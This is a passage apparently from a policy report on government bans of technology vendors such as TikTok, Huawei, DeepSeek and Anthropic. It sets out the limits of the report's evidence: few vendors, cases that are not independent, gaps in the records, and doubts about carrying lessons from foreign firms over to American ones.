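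### Limits of the evidence

The nine measures involve only a few vendors, and all but Anthropic are foreign. The cases are also not independent. For example, the DeepSeek bill copied the TikTok act, and the courts that ruled on Huawei and Anthropic read earlier decisions. The five explanations came from the same cases used to test them, which accounts for some of the fit, so only a new case can test them properly.

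The records also have gaps. Agencies usually report on their own removals, officials can withhold council orders from publication, and nobody outside the government knows how many waivers the Pentagon has granted for Claude. These gaps may make lawful exceptions look like uneven enforcement, or hide breaches of a ban that appears to be fully followed.

Lessons from foreign companies may not carry over to American ones. On March 9, days after the Pentagon notified Anthropic, the column *What TikTok and Huawei Can Teach Anthropic* (Thorbecke, 2026) predicted from the Chinese cases that such attacks bring "a lot of noise and remarkably little lasting damage". That was partly right, since civilian agencies have bought Claude again and Anthropic signed the White House's AI accord in September, but the Pentagon's exclusion of the company remains in force.
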